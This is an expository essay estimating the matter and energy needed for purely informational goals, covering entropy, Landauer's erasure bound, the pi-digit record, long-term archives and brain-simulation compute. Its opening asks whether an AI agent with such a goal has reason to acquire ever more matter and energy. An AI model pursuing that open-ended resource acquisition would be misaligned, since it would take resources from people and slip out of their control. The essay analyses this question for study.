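# How Much Matter and Energy a Purely Informational Goal Requires

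## The claim, and the physics needed to judge it

An informational goal is a goal whose success depends only on what some system computes, knows or stores. An agent might want as many digits of pi as possible, a complete record of its own history, proofs of theorems, or a great many simulated minds. A mind that cared only about such goals would still need the material world, because no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That leaves open how much infrastructure a given goal needs, which could be anything from a pocket calculator to a galaxy.

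We can distinguish three claims. The *necessity claim* is that every computation needs some matter and some free energy (energy that can still do work). The *scaling claim* is that more computation or storage needs more matter or more free energy. The *acquisition claim* is that an agent with an informational goal therefore has reason to acquire more matter and energy.

The necessity claim can be true while the acquisition claim is false. Take an agent that wants the first thousand digits of pi and nothing else. It needs a small computer and a little electricity, so the necessity claim holds. A million digits would have cost more, so the scaling claim holds as well. But once the agent has its thousand digits, a second computer adds nothing. (Whether such an agent would really stop there, or would go on checking its digits and guarding them, is a harder question, and more about motives than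 about physics.)

Many writers consider the opposite kind of goal, one with no upper limit. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why humans see no aliens, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. They reason that a civilisation whose goal is knowledge will spend its resources on processing and storage, and will keep producing more value as its resources grow. That may well be right for many goals, but it is an assumption about what agents want, which facts about heat or hardware cannot establish.

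### Many kinds of hardware, but never none

Mathematicians study algorithms without considering what they run on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this abstract computation and contrasts it with concrete computation, which happens in computers and brains. Platonists go further and hold that algorithms are abstract objects in their own right. The billionth digit of pi has its value whether or not anyone finds it out, so an agent content with that has nothing left to do. But an agent that wants to know the digit, or to have it written down, must run a computation. The theory of computation can be studied without physics, as the survey *Quantum Computation* points out, but running a program always involves the motion of some physical system.

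A computation needs some physical system to run on, but which one hardly matters. The same computation can run on gears, relays, transistors or magnets, provided the medium has enough parts that can vary independently and that somebody can organise and control.

An agent could also try to avoid spending matter and energy by declaring that a rock has already computed the digits it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock warming in the morning sun, passing through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If the first and third temperatures are labelled "0" and the other two "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, which is what a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. On the most permissive theory of computation, some such labelling is enough for the rock to count as performing that computation, and a few philosophers have concluded that any sufficiently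 complex object performs an enormous range of computations.

Stricter theories rule this out. One of them requires that the physical states would also follow the right sequence in other circumstances, and a rock at temperature T in the evening cools instead. Even without these theories, somebody who wanted to label the rock's states so that they spell out unknown digits of pi would first have to compute the digits, which takes hardware other than the rock.

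We can estimate the matter and energy that an informational goal requires without settling whether information is itself physical, because all sides of that dispute agree that storing a record takes a physical object. The physicist Rolf Landauer wrote in *Physica A* that information is "inevitably tied to a physical representation". Timpson, in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, calls it a truism that storing something requires something to store it in, and denies that this makes the stored information physical, just as a sentence belongs to a different category from the ink it is written in. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) sorts the literature into three camps, which treat information as a physical quantity like mass or charge, as a purely mathematical object, or as a structure that physical systems realise without being identical to it.

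Deutsch and Marletto, in *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), note that an object carries information only if it could have been in a different state. A working light switch carries one bit, but a switch rusted into the "on" position carries none. Frank, in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), states the condition precisely. The atoms in a working switch can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, some of which count as "on" and some as "off", and the two groups must not overlap, or no measurement could reliably tell them apart. So a *bit* is a pair of distinguishable physical states (strictly, two non-overlapping groups of them), and a computation is a controlled change of such states. A system with N distinguishable states holds log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so ten switches, which have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 joint settings, hold ten bits.

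### Entropy, temperature and free energy

*Entropy* measures how much remains unknown about which state a system is in. A fair die under a cup has six equally likely outcomes, and its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.58 bits. Two dice have 36 outcomes and exactly twice the entropy, which is the reason for using a logarithm. When the states have unequal probabilities $p_i$, the formula is

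$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is largest when all the states are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Physicists write the equal-probability case as $S = k \ln W$, where $W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. In those units one bit is $k \ln 2$, or roughly 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin.

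Frank argues that the entropy of a die and the entropy of a steam engine are the same thing. If a coin is under a cup, the probability of heads is the sum of the probabilities of all the atomic arrangements in which the coin lies heads up. The coin's total physical entropy is therefore the entropy of heads-or-tails (one bit) plus the uncertainty about the atoms that would remain after someone looked at the face, so information about the coin is part of its physical entropy. Some critics reply that heat and logic are too different to compare. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, answers them by replacing the intelligent being in the usual thought experiments with an automatic machine that obeys the ordinary laws of motion. We can then ask how much energy the machine needs to run, and how that amount depends on the mathematics of what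 it computes.

*Temperature* determines how much entropy comes with a given amount of heat. A joule of heat entering a body at absolute temperature $T$ raises its entropy by $1/T$, so it raises the entropy of a cold body more than that of a hot one. When a cup of coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) loses a joule to a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C), the coffee's entropy falls by 0.0029 joules per kelvin and the room's rises by 0.0034. Total entropy rises, which is why coffee cools but never reheats by itself.

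A *heat bath* is surroundings so large that absorbing heat does not noticeably change their temperature. A lake is a heat bath for a red-hot horseshoe, but a bucket of water is too small to be one. The distinction matters a good deal at cosmic scale. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, contrast the cosmic background radiation, which they treat as an effectively infinite bath, with bounded stores such as batteries, which a civilisation can manipulate and run down.

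Then there is the difference between energy and *free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can do work given its surroundings. A litre of water at 100 °C in a room at 20 °C gives up about 335 kilojoules as it cools. Even a perfect engine could turn only some of that into work, because the rest has to go into the room as heat. Bennett and colleagues give the formula for the maximum,

$$W = CT(\beta - 1 - \ln \beta)$$

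where $C$ is the heat capacity of the hot body, $T$ is the temperature of the bath and $\beta$ is the ratio of the two starting temperatures on the absolute scale. For the litre of water $\beta$ is 1.27 and the answer comes to about 39 kilojoules, under an eighth of the heat. In a room at 100 °C the same water would have no free energy at all. Experts trip over this too, or at least accuse one another of it: Bennett and colleagues charge Sandberg and colleagues with treating all of a store's internal energy as though it could do useful work.

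*Negentropy* is how far a system's entropy lies below the maximum possible for its energy. Learning that the die under the cup shows an even number reduces the possibilities from six to three, so the entropy falls by one bit and the negentropy rises from zero to one bit. Similarly, a litre of water at 100 °C beside a litre at 20 °C has an entropy about 61 joules per kelvin lower than the same two litres would have at a uniform 60 °C. Dividing this difference by $k \ln 2$ gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits of negentropy. Mixing the two litres removes this negentropy without changing their total energy.

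Bennett and colleagues regard negentropy as the basic resource that a computing civilisation uses up. The link between negentropy and information goes back to the physicist Léon Brillouin. Lairez (2025) argues in *Disentangling Brillouin’s negentropy law of information and Landauer’s law on data erasure* that people often confuse Brillouin's account of this link with Landauer's, and that Landauer's now prevails although Brillouin's has more robust foundations.

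*Dissipation* is the irreversible turning of free energy into heat. Pouring the hot water into the cold is one example. Braking a car is another, because the car's energy of motion ends up as warmth in the brake pads and then in the air, where it can't be used to drive the car again. Moving heat does not have to be dissipative. Bennett and colleagues describe a charged battery that drives a heat pump, cooling one body and warming another. An ideal pump could then run backwards and recharge the battery.

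### Operations that can and cannot be undone

The remaining distinction is logical, but it has physical consequences. An operation is *logically reversible* if its input can always be recovered from its output. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible because each output can only have come from one input. AND, which takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

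Whether an operation loses information is not always obvious. Bennett points out that copying data into a blank register is reversible, and so is wiping one of two copies known to be identical, since the remaining copy can be used to restore the other. But a program can lose information without an explicit delete command. If two branches lead to the same next step and nothing records which one ran, the machine has discarded a bit. These losses matter for energy use because, by Landauer's principle, each must release a minimum amount of heat.

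### Energy tied up, invested and used up

"How much energy does this computation need?" is an ambiguous question, and many bad estimates come from answering the wrong version of it.

A computer's mass is energy, by $E = mc^2$. A 200-gram phone has about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules of it, some three hundred billion times what a 15-watt-hour battery holds. This energy is *tied up* in the phone, and practically all of it is still there after a day's use. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd describes it as locked up in the mass of the particles, leaving only an infinitesimal fraction to perform logic. The real drawback of tying up energy is that nobody can use the same matter for something else in the meantime.

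Performing an operation also requires putting energy into the part of the machine that changes state. In principle, the machine can recover this energy. In Lloyd's account, the computer takes energy from a store such as a battery, uses it in a logic gate, and returns it afterwards. A hybrid car does something similar when it slows down and uses its motion to recharge its battery. The quantum limits on computing speed concern this kind of energy, which must be present during the operation but need not be lost.

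The remaining kind is free energy that is *used up*, meaning it ends as heat in the surroundings and does no more work. This is the only kind that needs constant replacement or shows up on an electricity bill.

People have long confused the energy present in a computation with the energy lost in it. Landauer (1991), in *Information is physical*, recalls that it once seemed natural to associate an energy of about $kT$ with each logic gate and then assume that the machine must dissipate it at every step. Others used the uncertainty principle to calculate how much energy a very fast operation must involve, and assumed that this energy was also lost. According to Lloyd, John von Neumann speculated incorrectly in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least $kT \ln 2$.

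Landauer concluded that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step. This does not refute the free-energy half of the necessity claim, because a computation can still require some energy in total. Sandberg and colleagues accept that reversible computing avoids most of the energy use, but note that making blank memory and correcting errors still require irreversible operations. Bennett and colleagues add friction, since in the most realistic models, driving a computation forward at any finite speed produces some entropy. So the free-energy half of the claim depends on errors, speed and blank memory, and needs an argument, while the matter half is close to a truism.

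The first step in estimating the matter and energy an informational goal requires is therefore to convert the goal into a number of bits to store and operations to perform. The second is to calculate the energy needed for the erasures among those operations, and how many of them reversible computing can avoid. The third is to work out how much matter it takes to hold the bits and perform the operations in the time available, and whether the heat can escape. Comparing the result with existing computers and brains then shows how far the theoretical minimum is from anything anyone has built. Comparing the energy requirement with a supply, such as a star's output over its lifetime, shows how much computation that supply could support. The acquisition claim comes last because it depends on these numbers and also on what the agent wants.

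## Stating an informational goal as a computation

"Know more mathematics" is an informational goal, but nobody can work out what it costs until somebody turns it into numbers. An estimate needs:

- the bits the system must store, counting working memory as well as results
- the logical operations it must perform
- the bits it erases along the way
- the error rate that the goal tolerates
- the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before
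- the deadline, if there is one
- the duration for which the results must last
- whether the goal is satiable, meaning that finite resources can achieve it fully, after which more resources add nothing

The number of operations and the deadline together determine the required speed, so 10<sup>20</sup> operations within a year means about three trillion per second. The longest chain of dependent operations limits how much extra hardware can help. A billion machines can do a billion independent sums a billion times faster than one machine, but they don't help if each sum depends on the previous answer.

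*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) uses a shorter list: capacity, energy, and the physical substrate with its extent in space. This list suits the paper's question of where in the universe computation could happen. Estimating the matter and energy required for a particular goal also requires knowing how many errors are acceptable and when the computation is finished.

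### Digits of pi without end

Suppose an agent wants to get and keep as many digits of pi as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used such an agent as an example. The digits have no other use. ScienceAlert's *Pi Day* (2026), citing NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that anyone who knew the diameter of the observable universe would need only about 37 decimals to work out its circumference with an error no bigger than a hydrogen atom.

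A decimal digit has ten possible values, so storing one takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.32, bits. A trillion digits therefore take about 415 gigabytes.

The operations depend on the algorithm, and the standard one uses a formula that the Chudnovsky brothers published in 1988, an infinite sum in which each further term fixes about 14 more digits. Adding the terms one by one would be slow, because the numbers soon become very long. *Fast multiprecision evaluation of series of rational numbers* describes the usual solution, *binary splitting*. The program repeatedly halves the range of terms until each piece has fewer than five. It reduces each piece to a few whole numbers, then combines the pieces in pairs, using a few multiplications for each pair. For 314 trillion digits there are about 22 trillion terms but fewer than fifty rounds of halving, so the longest chain of dependent steps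 is short compared with the total work, and many processors can share that work.

According to Alexander Yee, in *Formulas and Algorithms*, the work of computing $n$ digits of pi grows as $n(\log n)^3$ if multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n \log n$ steps. Going from one billion digits to ten billion should then multiply the time by 10 × (10/9)<sup>3</sup>, or 13.7. Yee wrote y-cruncher, the program behind the recent pi records, and in *y-cruncher* he gives up-to-date timings of both sizes for four high-end desktop processors. On these, the factor lies between 13.5 and 14.1. The work per digit therefore rises slowly with the number of digits. By the same formula, the average digit in a run of a quadrillion takes less than five times the work of the average digit in a run of a billion.

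StorageReview (2025), a trade publication that tests data-centre equipment, computed 314 trillion digits of pi between July and November 2025 on a single server with 384 processor cores and forty solid-state drives. Guinness World Records confirmed the record in *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), and it still stood in October 2026. The run took about 110 days and used 4,305 kilowatt-hours, or about 49 millionths of a joule per digit. The average power was about 1,600 watts, roughly that of a hair dryer, and the electricity cost $517 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

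At 3.32 bits per digit, the finished digits need only about 130 terabytes, but the calculation used 1,606 terabytes of disk at its peak, twelve times as much. The program wrote 127 petabytes to the drives and read 148 petabytes back, each around a thousand times the size of the answer.

The energy figure depends on the machine as much as on the goal. The previous record, 300 trillion digits, ran on a cluster with separate shared storage, and StorageReview puts its consumption at 33,600 kilowatt-hours, about eight times as much per digit. (StorageReview measured its own machine and only estimated its rival's, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.)

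Checking adds a little more. Yee's list counts a pi computation as a record only after a different formula has confirmed it. For the 2021 record, the computation took 108 days and the verification 34.4 hours. Verification is faster because some formulas give binary digits at a chosen position without the earlier ones. The verifier can therefore compare just a short stretch near the end, where an error almost anywhere in the run would probably show up. In principle an agent could produce every digit this way and save a great deal of memory, but it would need far too many operations to be practical. In 2013 the check of Yee and Kondo's computation, described in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, took 46 hours for a single stretch.

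Hardware failures matter more than the final check. Disk errors interrupted the 2013 run five times, and Numberworld's *News (2025)* records about 50 days of downtime during the 225-day, 300-trillion-digit run. Programs therefore save *checkpoints*, copies of their intermediate state that they can restart from. The largest checkpoint in StorageReview's run was 851 terabytes, more than six times the size of the answer.

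Each of these runs had a target, so its goal was satiable. The goal "as many digits as possible" is not satiable, so it has no total resource requirement, only a requirement for each further digit. A deadline also changes the calculation. Yee roughly estimates that a pi computation that would take more than two or three years is better postponed, because future hardware would finish it sooner.

### An archive for a billion years

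Suppose an agent wants to keep a fixed archive of 10<sup>24</sup> bits for a billion years. It computes almost nothing, so nearly all the matter and energy it needs depends on the duration and the tolerated error rate. If it accepts losing about one bit over that time, each bit's probability of failing can be no more than about 10<sup>−33</sup> per year.

Sandberg and colleagues describe two ways in which a stored bit can flip by itself. Heat can push it over the energy barrier between its 0 and its 1, with a probability proportional to $e^{-E_b/kT}$, where $E_b$ is the height of the barrier. Or it can tunnel through the barrier, a quantum effect with a probability of roughly

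$$e^{-2r\sqrt{2mE_b}/\hbar}$$

where $m$ is the mass of the part that moves, $r$ is the size of the bit and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Because these are exponentials, slightly higher barriers and heavier bits suppress errors enormously. If heat jostles each bit a trillion times a second, a barrier of about 121 $kT$ keeps the expected number of thermal flips in the entire archive down to one. At room temperature that is a little less than the energy of a single bond between two carbon atoms.

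Bits also fail through radiation, chemical decay and wear. Suppose that one bit in a million fails each year, and that the agent keeps several copies, compares them annually and keeps the majority value. With three copies, a bit is lost when two of them fail in the same year, which happens with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Over the whole archive and a billion years, this means 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> lost bits. Eleven copies reduce the expected loss to about half a bit. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which copies on the same planet would not. Error-correcting codes, which spread the redundancy over large blocks of data, can give the same protection with far less extra storage.

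Repairs also require erasing bits. To repair a failed bit, the machine must first locate it. Identifying one bit in a million takes about 20 bits of information, which the machine must then erase to reuse the memory. Eleven copies contain about 10<sup>25</sup> bits, so about 10<sup>28</sup> failures would occur in a billion years, and repairing them would erase about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits. That is 20,000 times the 10<sup>25</sup> erasures needed to prepare the blank memory.

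Whether this goal is satiable depends on how the agent states the error rate. A finite amount of matter and energy is enough to "lose no more than one bit on average", but no finite amount is enough to "keep the archive as safe as possible", because one more copy, or a copy around another star, always lowers the risk a little further.

### One theorem, then stop

An agent that wants to prove one theorem and then stop has a satiable goal if a proof exists, but nobody can say beforehand how many operations finding the proof will take. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis is of this type.

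Checking a fully formal proof takes little computation, since a program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Finding the proof is harder. The crudest method is to try every string of symbols in order of length. A proof 300 bits long, about sixty letters, is one of 2<sup>300</sup> strings of that length, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Mathematicians and theorem-proving programs do vastly better, but how much better depends on the theorem and on ideas that nobody has had yet.

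There may also be no proof to find. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine in advance whether a computation will finish. Scharf and Witkowski count these among the mathematical limits on computation, which better hardware cannot remove. An agent could search forever for a nonexistent proof without learning that it should give up.

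The sensible way to estimate how much computation such a goal requires is to fix a number of operations, say 10<sup>30</sup>, and ask how likely it is to be enough. If the agent's goal includes giving up after that many operations, then the computation required has an upper limit.

### Running a mind

The resources needed to run simulated minds are uncertain in a different way, because researchers disagree about what the computation is. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. He measured computing power in *floating-point operations* (FLOPs), which are arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation.

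The method he relies on most counts the brain's working parts. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each receives an electrical spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If imitating the effect of one spike takes between 1 and 100 FLOPs, the product is somewhere from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs per second. The computer must also work out when each of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons fires, and the cost of that depends heavily on the model:

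| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per neuron | FLOPs per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 per millisecond | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the cell's electrical currents | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | 10<sup>7</sup> per millisecond | about 10<sup>21</sup> |
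| Detailed simulation of a branching cortical neuron | perhaps 10<sup>10</sup> per millisecond | perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> |

That range spans eleven powers of ten. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 10<sup>17</sup> as his high-end figure.

Another method starts from a piece of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina. He assumed a million output cells, ten edge or motion detections per second for each, and 100 calculations per detection, which gives a billion calculations per second. A more recent neural network that predicts the output of retinal cells needs about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOPs per second for each cell, or 10<sup>13</sup> for a million of them. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though the retina is one of the best-understood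 circuits in the nervous system. Of the remaining methods, one uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and another uses the rate at which the brain's parts communicate.

Counting parts can easily overestimate computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a billion clock cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs per second, but the chip manages about 10<sup>14</sup>, so someone who did not know how it worked would overestimate its power by a factor of 200,000. Counting the brain's parts may overestimate its computation in the same way, since whole groups of neurons often seem to represent a single quantity. But updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, would raise the starting figure to 10<sup>17</sup> or 10<sup>18</sup>.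 All these models deserve only modest confidence. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Overall, he thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second would more likely than not be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second for eighty years would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs.

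But "enough" here means enough to perform the tasks a human brain can perform, given the right software. An agent that values minds for their own sake may not count everything that passes this test as a mind. If it insists on copying the electrical behaviour of every branch of every neuron, the last row of the table applies, and the same amount of computation runs only a billionth as many minds. The agent's definition of a mind may therefore affect the matter and energy it needs more than any improvement in hardware.

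### From floating-point operations to bit operations and erasures

Physical limits apply to changes of individual bits, and a FLOP involves many such changes. In the ordinary 32-bit format, each number has 24 significant binary digits, so long multiplication of two numbers takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. Adding these up takes about 550 small adding circuits of five logic gates each. The total is about 3,300 bit operations, plus some for the exponents and rounding. The same method gives about 17,000 for the 64-bit format and about 340 for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers. More efficient circuits need fewer operations, and an addition needs far fewer than a multiplication.

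A reasonable conversion is therefore between a thousand and ten thousand bit operations per FLOP. A brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second becomes 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> bit operations per second, and somebody who forgot to convert would be out by three or four powers of ten. (The imitation of a spike may not need 32-bit precision, in which case the figure would be lower.)

Counting every bit operation as an erasure overestimates how much information a computation loses. A 32-bit multiplication takes in 64 bits and produces 32. It need not lose any information if the computer keeps both inputs, but it loses about 32 bits if the result replaces them. An ordinary chip loses far more because it also discards the intermediate results of its gates, but this extra loss depends on the chip's design more than on multiplication itself.

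The pi record shows how far apart the counts of bit operations and erasures can be. StorageReview's program wrote about 10<sup>18</sup> bits to drives that hold 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so it overwrote their contents some sixty times. It didn't first undo the calculations that had produced the old data, so nearly all of those bits count as erased. An upper limit on the operations comes from assuming that all 384 cores ran at three billion cycles per second for the 107 days of computing time, with 32 FLOPs per cycle. That makes about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, or several times 10<sup>24</sup> bit operations in the 64-bit format. This limit is several million times the number of erasures on the drives. The actual number of erasures, which includes those inside the processors, is somewhere in between.

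Counts of operations also leave out memory and communication. Carlsmith deliberately assumes that the computer has enough of both to keep its arithmetic units busy, but warns that in practice they often limit brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the spiking model in the table, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every synapse in his own simulation of a brain, so his program used extra operations to recompute the brain's anatomy at every time step.

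No such trade removes the delays caused by the speed of light. Scharf and Witkowski mention these delays as a problem for a "Dyson brain", a computer built around a star. Light takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A machine of that size could check many candidate proofs in parallel, but a single mind spread across it could not think at close to human speed.

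## The minimum energy cost of erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that for every random bit a computer erases, it must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat into surroundings at temperature $T$. This minimum, the *Landauer bound*, is the same for magnets, transistors and abacus beads because it comes from counting states. We can use it to calculate the minimum energy needed for a given number of erasures.

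### One particle in a box

Imagine a box that sits in a heat bath at temperature $T$ and contains a single gas particle. A removable partition divides it into two equal chambers. A particle on the left stands for 0 and a particle on the right for 1, and nobody knows which side it is on. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the left, using a procedure that works wherever it started. For example:

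1. Pull out the partition, so that the particle roams the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston from the right chamber, which is now empty.

The second step takes work, because the particle keeps hitting the piston. A single particle in a volume $V$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/V$, so squeezing it from the full volume $V_0$ into half of it takes

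$$W = \int_{V_0/2}^{V_0} \frac{kT}{V}\, dV = kT \ln 2$$

The bath keeps the particle at a constant temperature and therefore at a constant average energy, so all of this work ends up in the bath as heat.

That only shows that $kT \ln 2$ is enough. Entropy explains why no device could use less. Erasure takes the bit from two equally likely states, with an entropy of $k \ln 2$, to a single state with no entropy. The laws of motion never take two different states of the whole arrangement (box, machinery and bath) to the same final state, so some difference between "started on the left" and "started on the right" must persist somewhere. If it persists in a readable part of the computer, the bit has only moved. Otherwise it is in the motion of the bath's molecules, and the bath's entropy has risen by at least $k \ln 2$. For a bath at temperature $T$, that means absorbing at least $kT \ln 2$ of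 heat.

Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, get the same result for a two-state quantum system without any piston. They start with both states at the same energy and slowly raise the energy $E$ of state 1, while the system exchanges heat with the bath. The probability of finding the system in state 1 is then

$$\frac{e^{-E/kT}}{1 + e^{-E/kT}}$$

and raising the level by a small amount $dE$ takes this probability times $dE$ of work. As the level rises, the system is less and less likely to be in state 1, so each further increase takes less work. The total, from zero to infinity, is $kT \ln 2$.

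At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the bound is 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. At 2.7 kelvin, about the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, it is 2.58 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. The bath must absorb the same entropy in both cases, but a colder bath absorbs it with less heat.

The Landauer bound therefore sets a very low minimum energy for the billion-year archive. Blanking 10<sup>24</sup> random bits at 300 kelvin to make room for it takes at least 2.9 kilojoules, about a twentieth of the energy in a phone battery. Making room for eleven copies takes at least about 32 kilojoules. The 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> erasures needed for repairs take at least about 160 kilowatt-hours in total, which is an average power of 18 billionths of a watt over a billion years.

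All these figures apply to random bits. If a machine has a record of a bit's value, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, which compresses nothing. A bit that is 90% likely to be 0 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the minimum heat for erasing it is 0.33 $kT$ instead of 0.69 $kT$.

Erasing a random bit at exactly the Landauer bound is logically irreversible, but it does not increase total entropy, because the bath gains exactly as much entropy as the bit loses. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives the heat as the bound plus the temperature times the total entropy produced, so only heat above the bound reflects new entropy. The process can also run in reverse. If the particle is known to be on the left, it can push a piston outwards until it fills the box, turning $kT \ln 2$ of the bath's heat into work and leaving a random bit behind. According to the review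 *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, Koski and colleagues extracted nearly this much work per bit from a single electron at about 0.1 kelvin. Blank memory can therefore be used to obtain work. Erasing known data as though it were random wastes the work it could have provided, because the bath's entropy rises although the data had none to lose. Digits that a computer has just calculated are known data in this sense, so reversible computing can clear them without this waste.

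### Operations that erase nothing

Landauer's argument does not imply von Neumann's rule that every operation must dissipate $kT \ln 2$. For instance, turning the box around performs a NOT, but the box still has two possible states, so no entropy has to leave it.

Measurements indicate that a logically reversible operation can dissipate less energy than the Landauer bound, the minimum for erasing a bit. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment in which such an operation on a bit with an energy of 30 $kT$ dissipated only 0.01 $kT$, about a seventieth of the bound.

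This makes a great difference to an estimate. The record computation of 314 trillion digits of pi performed at most several times 10<sup>24</sup> bit operations and overwrote about 10<sup>18</sup> bits on its drives. At 300 kelvin, von Neumann's rule would give a minimum of the order of 10 kilojoules, whereas the erasures on the drives have a minimum of 3 thousandths of a joule. (Erasures inside the processors come on top of that, and nobody has counted them.)

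### Tests with beads, magnets and atoms

Nobody tested the bound directly for half a century, because 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules is too little heat for a thermometer to measure. The physicist Ken Sekimoto showed that experimenters can instead calculate the work done on a particle and the heat it gives off, if they record its path and know the forces on it at every moment. The method leaves out the energy that the lasers, cameras and computers consume, which is vastly greater.

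The first direct test was done in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. A laser beam that switched between two spots 10,000 times a second held the bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. At first the energy barrier between the wells was more than 8 $kT$ high, so the bead would hop across by itself only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 $kT$, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the 0 well, and then brightened the laser again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

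The average heat fell as they allowed more time. Extrapolating to unlimited time gave 0.72 $kT$, against a predicted 0.69.

The erasure was imperfect, however. The bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising again, so at most about 95% of runs ended in the right well. A less reliable erasure has a lower minimum. If the bit ends in the chosen state with probability $p$, the bound becomes

$$Q \ge kT\,[\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

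which is 0.64 $kT$ at 99% and only 0.19 $kT$ at 80%. One set of 40-second runs pushed the bead into the right well about 80% of the time, and its average heat was 0.26 $kT$. For the main result, Bérut and colleagues instead averaged the heat over successful runs only, as an approximation to perfect erasure. They also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, but estimated it with simulations. (They give this estimate both as 0.7 $kT$ and as a tenth of the bound. The two can't both be right, and 0.07 $kT$ is presumably what they meant.)

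Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided most of these problems. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and every 10 milliseconds a computer set the voltages on nearby electrodes to push the particle as two wells would. Because the wells existed only in software, the experimenters could shape them as they liked, and with a barrier of 13 $kT$ the particle practically never hopped by accident. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 $kT$ of work in the limit of long runs. A control, in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells so that the particle was equally likely to end on either side, took 0.05 ± 0.03 $kT$. This shows that the work is needed to reduce two states to one rather than to manipulate the particle.

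In some individual runs the work was below the bound, or even negative, because the particle happened to drift the right way. An agent can't exploit such luck when erasing many bits, because the variations average out. If the work for each of 10<sup>24</sup> independent bits varies by about $kT$, the total will typically differ from its expected value by around one part in a trillion.

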